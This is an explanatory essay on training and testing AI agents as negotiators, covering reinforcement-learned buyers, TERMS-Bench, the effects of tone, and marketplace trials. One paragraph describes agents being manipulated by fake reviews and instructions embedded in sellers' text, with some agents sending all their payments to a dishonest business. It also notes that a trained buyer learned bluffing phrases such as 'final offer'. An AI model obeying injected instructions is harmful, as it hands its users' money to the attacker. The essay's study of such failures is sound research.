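Researchers trained neural networks to negotiate in words well before today's chat models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected a large set of negotiations between people and trained agents on them. Agents that learned to produce likely human replies could negotiate, but they did much better when their training and choice of replies also aimed at a good result. An agent trained only to imitate people learns to accept where people accepted in similar conversations, whereas training on results ties acceptance to what the deal is worth to the agent.

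In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer purely on such results. Both buyer and seller were copies of Qwen3-30B, but only the buyer learned. Each training step ran eight negotiations for each of 64 products and made the replies from the more successful negotiations more likely. The buyer's reward was its share of the gain, as defined above, if it made a deal, 0 if it made no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

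One of the test products was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. A price of $30 gives a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79, while a price of $56 gives 0, the same as walking away. This reward discourages both errors, but it also encourages the buyer to refuse good offers to get better ones. A buyer offered a deal worth 0.4 does better on average by holding out for 0.8 if the seller agrees more than half the time.

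Early in its 60 training steps, the buyer began making much lower opening offers, and by about step 12 they were so low that many negotiations failed. It then raised them a little and closed more deals. From about step 30 its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90 per cent of the possible deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion.

The table compares the results on 128 products that the buyer had not trained on. GPT-5.4, which now has successors, used a high level of reasoning.

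| Buyer | Possible deals missed, Qwen3-30B seller | Average reward | Possible deals missed, GPT-5.4 seller | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 27% | 0.01 | 40% | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 8% | 0.77 | 25% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 0.40 | 9% | 0.18 |

With the seller it had trained with, the buyer improved in every respect. It missed fewer deals, and it offered more than its budget in only 0.1 per cent of negotiations, down from 10 per cent. With the unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller, it missed nearly three times as many possible deals as a GPT-5.4 buyer. It still earned more than twice as much, because the deals it made were much better for it.

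The seller also loses when a negotiation fails. The GPT-5.4 seller kept about 34 per cent of the possible gain per negotiation against the trained buyer, compared with 73 per cent against a GPT-5.4 buyer. Together, the two sides realised 75 per cent of the possible gain with the trained buyer and 91 per cent with the GPT-5.4 buyer. In successful deals with the Qwen seller, the trained buyer got 84 per cent of the gain and the GPT-5.4 buyer got 44 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe other models' smaller shares as a strategic failure, but 44 per cent is close to the even split of the Nash bargaining solution.

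### Did the buyer learn to accept?

Much of what the trained buyer learned was how to make offers. In the cologne example, the untrained model offered $50 and then its full $56, while the trained buyer offered $10, $25 and finally $30. The seller accepted the final offer each time. In both conversations, the only offers the buyer could have accepted were the prices the seller mentioned when refusing. After training, the buyer would still have to recognise when a seller had reached its real limit.

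Liu and colleagues ran a better test with a seller instructed to refuse almost every offer and hold out for the most it could get. The trained buyer reached a deal in 40 per cent of these negotiations, compared with about 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and less than 1 per cent for the untrained buyer. The trained buyer's average reward across all the negotiations was 0.12, so it got roughly 0.3 of the gain when it made a deal. It could evidently settle for much less than the 0.84 it usually got.

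Some of the other models' refusals may have been correct, because a stubborn seller might insist on a price above the buyer's budget. The untrained model often tried to meet such a seller's price by offering more than its budget. It broke its budget in 37 per cent of negotiations, so its low deal rate does not show that it was firm.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators (2026)* reports a similar change in small language models trained on several kinds of negotiation. Before training, the models often hurried towards agreement when they met resistance, even if this gave away much of the gain. Afterwards they chose their concessions more carefully. In games with several resources to divide, success required protecting the most valuable ones and giving up those that mattered less. Dividing several resources is closer to finding a compromise than bargaining over a single price, because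 both sides may gain if they value the resources differently.

In bargaining over second-hand goods, however, the trained buyer became much more demanding. With a target of $80 and a list price of $100, its opening offer would average about $50. Reinforcement learning also taught it to use phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit", which appeared in 13 per cent of its messages. These phrases are bluffs unless the buyer does walk away. If it does, a buyer and a seller both trained this way could miss many deals, much as opponent-shaping agents trained on pliable partners fail with each other. Liu's experiment could not test this, because the seller never learned.

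Designers can also train acceptance separately from offers, as Chang did with two neural networks. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) includes two such designs in a tournament alongside language models. Both learned to make offers by imitating another program. The simpler one decides whether to accept by comparing the other side's offer with its own last offer.

Its designers first had the agent compare each incoming offer with the one it was about to make, and it accepted far too early. Suppose a buyer has offered $30 and plans to offer $40 next, and the seller now asks for $38. That looks like a bargain next to $40, but the buyer has not yet found out whether the seller would take $35. In the second design, a separate model estimates the probability that the agent should accept, and the agent accepts if the estimate is 50 per cent or more. Testing that model on offers of known value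 would show how often it wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects.

### Good terms or a friendly tone?

Developers train chat models to be helpful and polite, so a model might accept an offer because it tends to agree with people rather than because the terms are good. High deal rates fit both explanations. The 600 impossible negotiations in TERMS-Bench are better evidence, because a model that agreed to anything would have accepted many bad deals there, and almost none of the models did. But the models had explicit price limits, and a model can stay within a limit and still accept offers within it too readily.

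Changing the other side's tone is another way to separate the explanations. Liu and colleagues told some sellers to beg for a higher price. The table shows average rewards.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging seller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Sympathy can explain at most a small part of the difference in reward between the untrained models and the trained buyer, although Liu and colleagues blame the untrained models' low rewards on "artificial empathy". These models earned little even from the neutral seller, and begging reduced GPT-5.4's reward by less than it reduced the trained buyer's. The comparison between the begging and neutral sellers is imperfect because a seller told to beg may set different prices or refuse more offers.

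TERMS-Bench avoids this problem because the messages never change the program's moves. Some versions of the program express its attitude in words, for example by sounding ready to concede, while matching versions hide it. All 13 models got a smaller share of the gain when they could see these signals, which should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically clear for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models conceded too much to a warm counterpart and reacted badly to pressure.

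Tone therefore affects what these models agree to, though not by much. The effect shrank in all eleven models that bargained over real products with known price histories, perhaps because the price histories gave them a firmer idea of a reasonable price. Since the effect appears in the final share of the gain, it may come from the models' own offers as much as from what they accept.

False claims had a larger effect on some models in the Magentic Marketplace. Businesses presented customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews or text disguised as instructions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 was largely unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the dishonest business, and disguised instructions could lead them to send it all their payments. An agent that follows such instructions is not weighing the terms at all, but more because it fails to tell data from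 instructions than because it tends to be agreeable.

In Anthropic's trial, some employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively and others asked them to be friendly. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. This suggests that politeness may not be the main problem, though a modest effect could have gone undetected with only 69 people.

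A direct test would give a model the same series of offers in friendly, neutral and hostile wording, with some slightly better than its fallback and some slightly worse, and record which it accepts. A model that responds only to the terms would give the same answers in all three tones. A model biased towards agreement would accept more of the bad offers when the wording was friendly, and one that reacts to insults would refuse more of the good offers when the wording was hostile. Some offers would have to be final, and the model would have to know this, because otherwise a refusal might just be haggling. The TERMS-Bench program could make such offers with little change because it already sets prices independently of wording.
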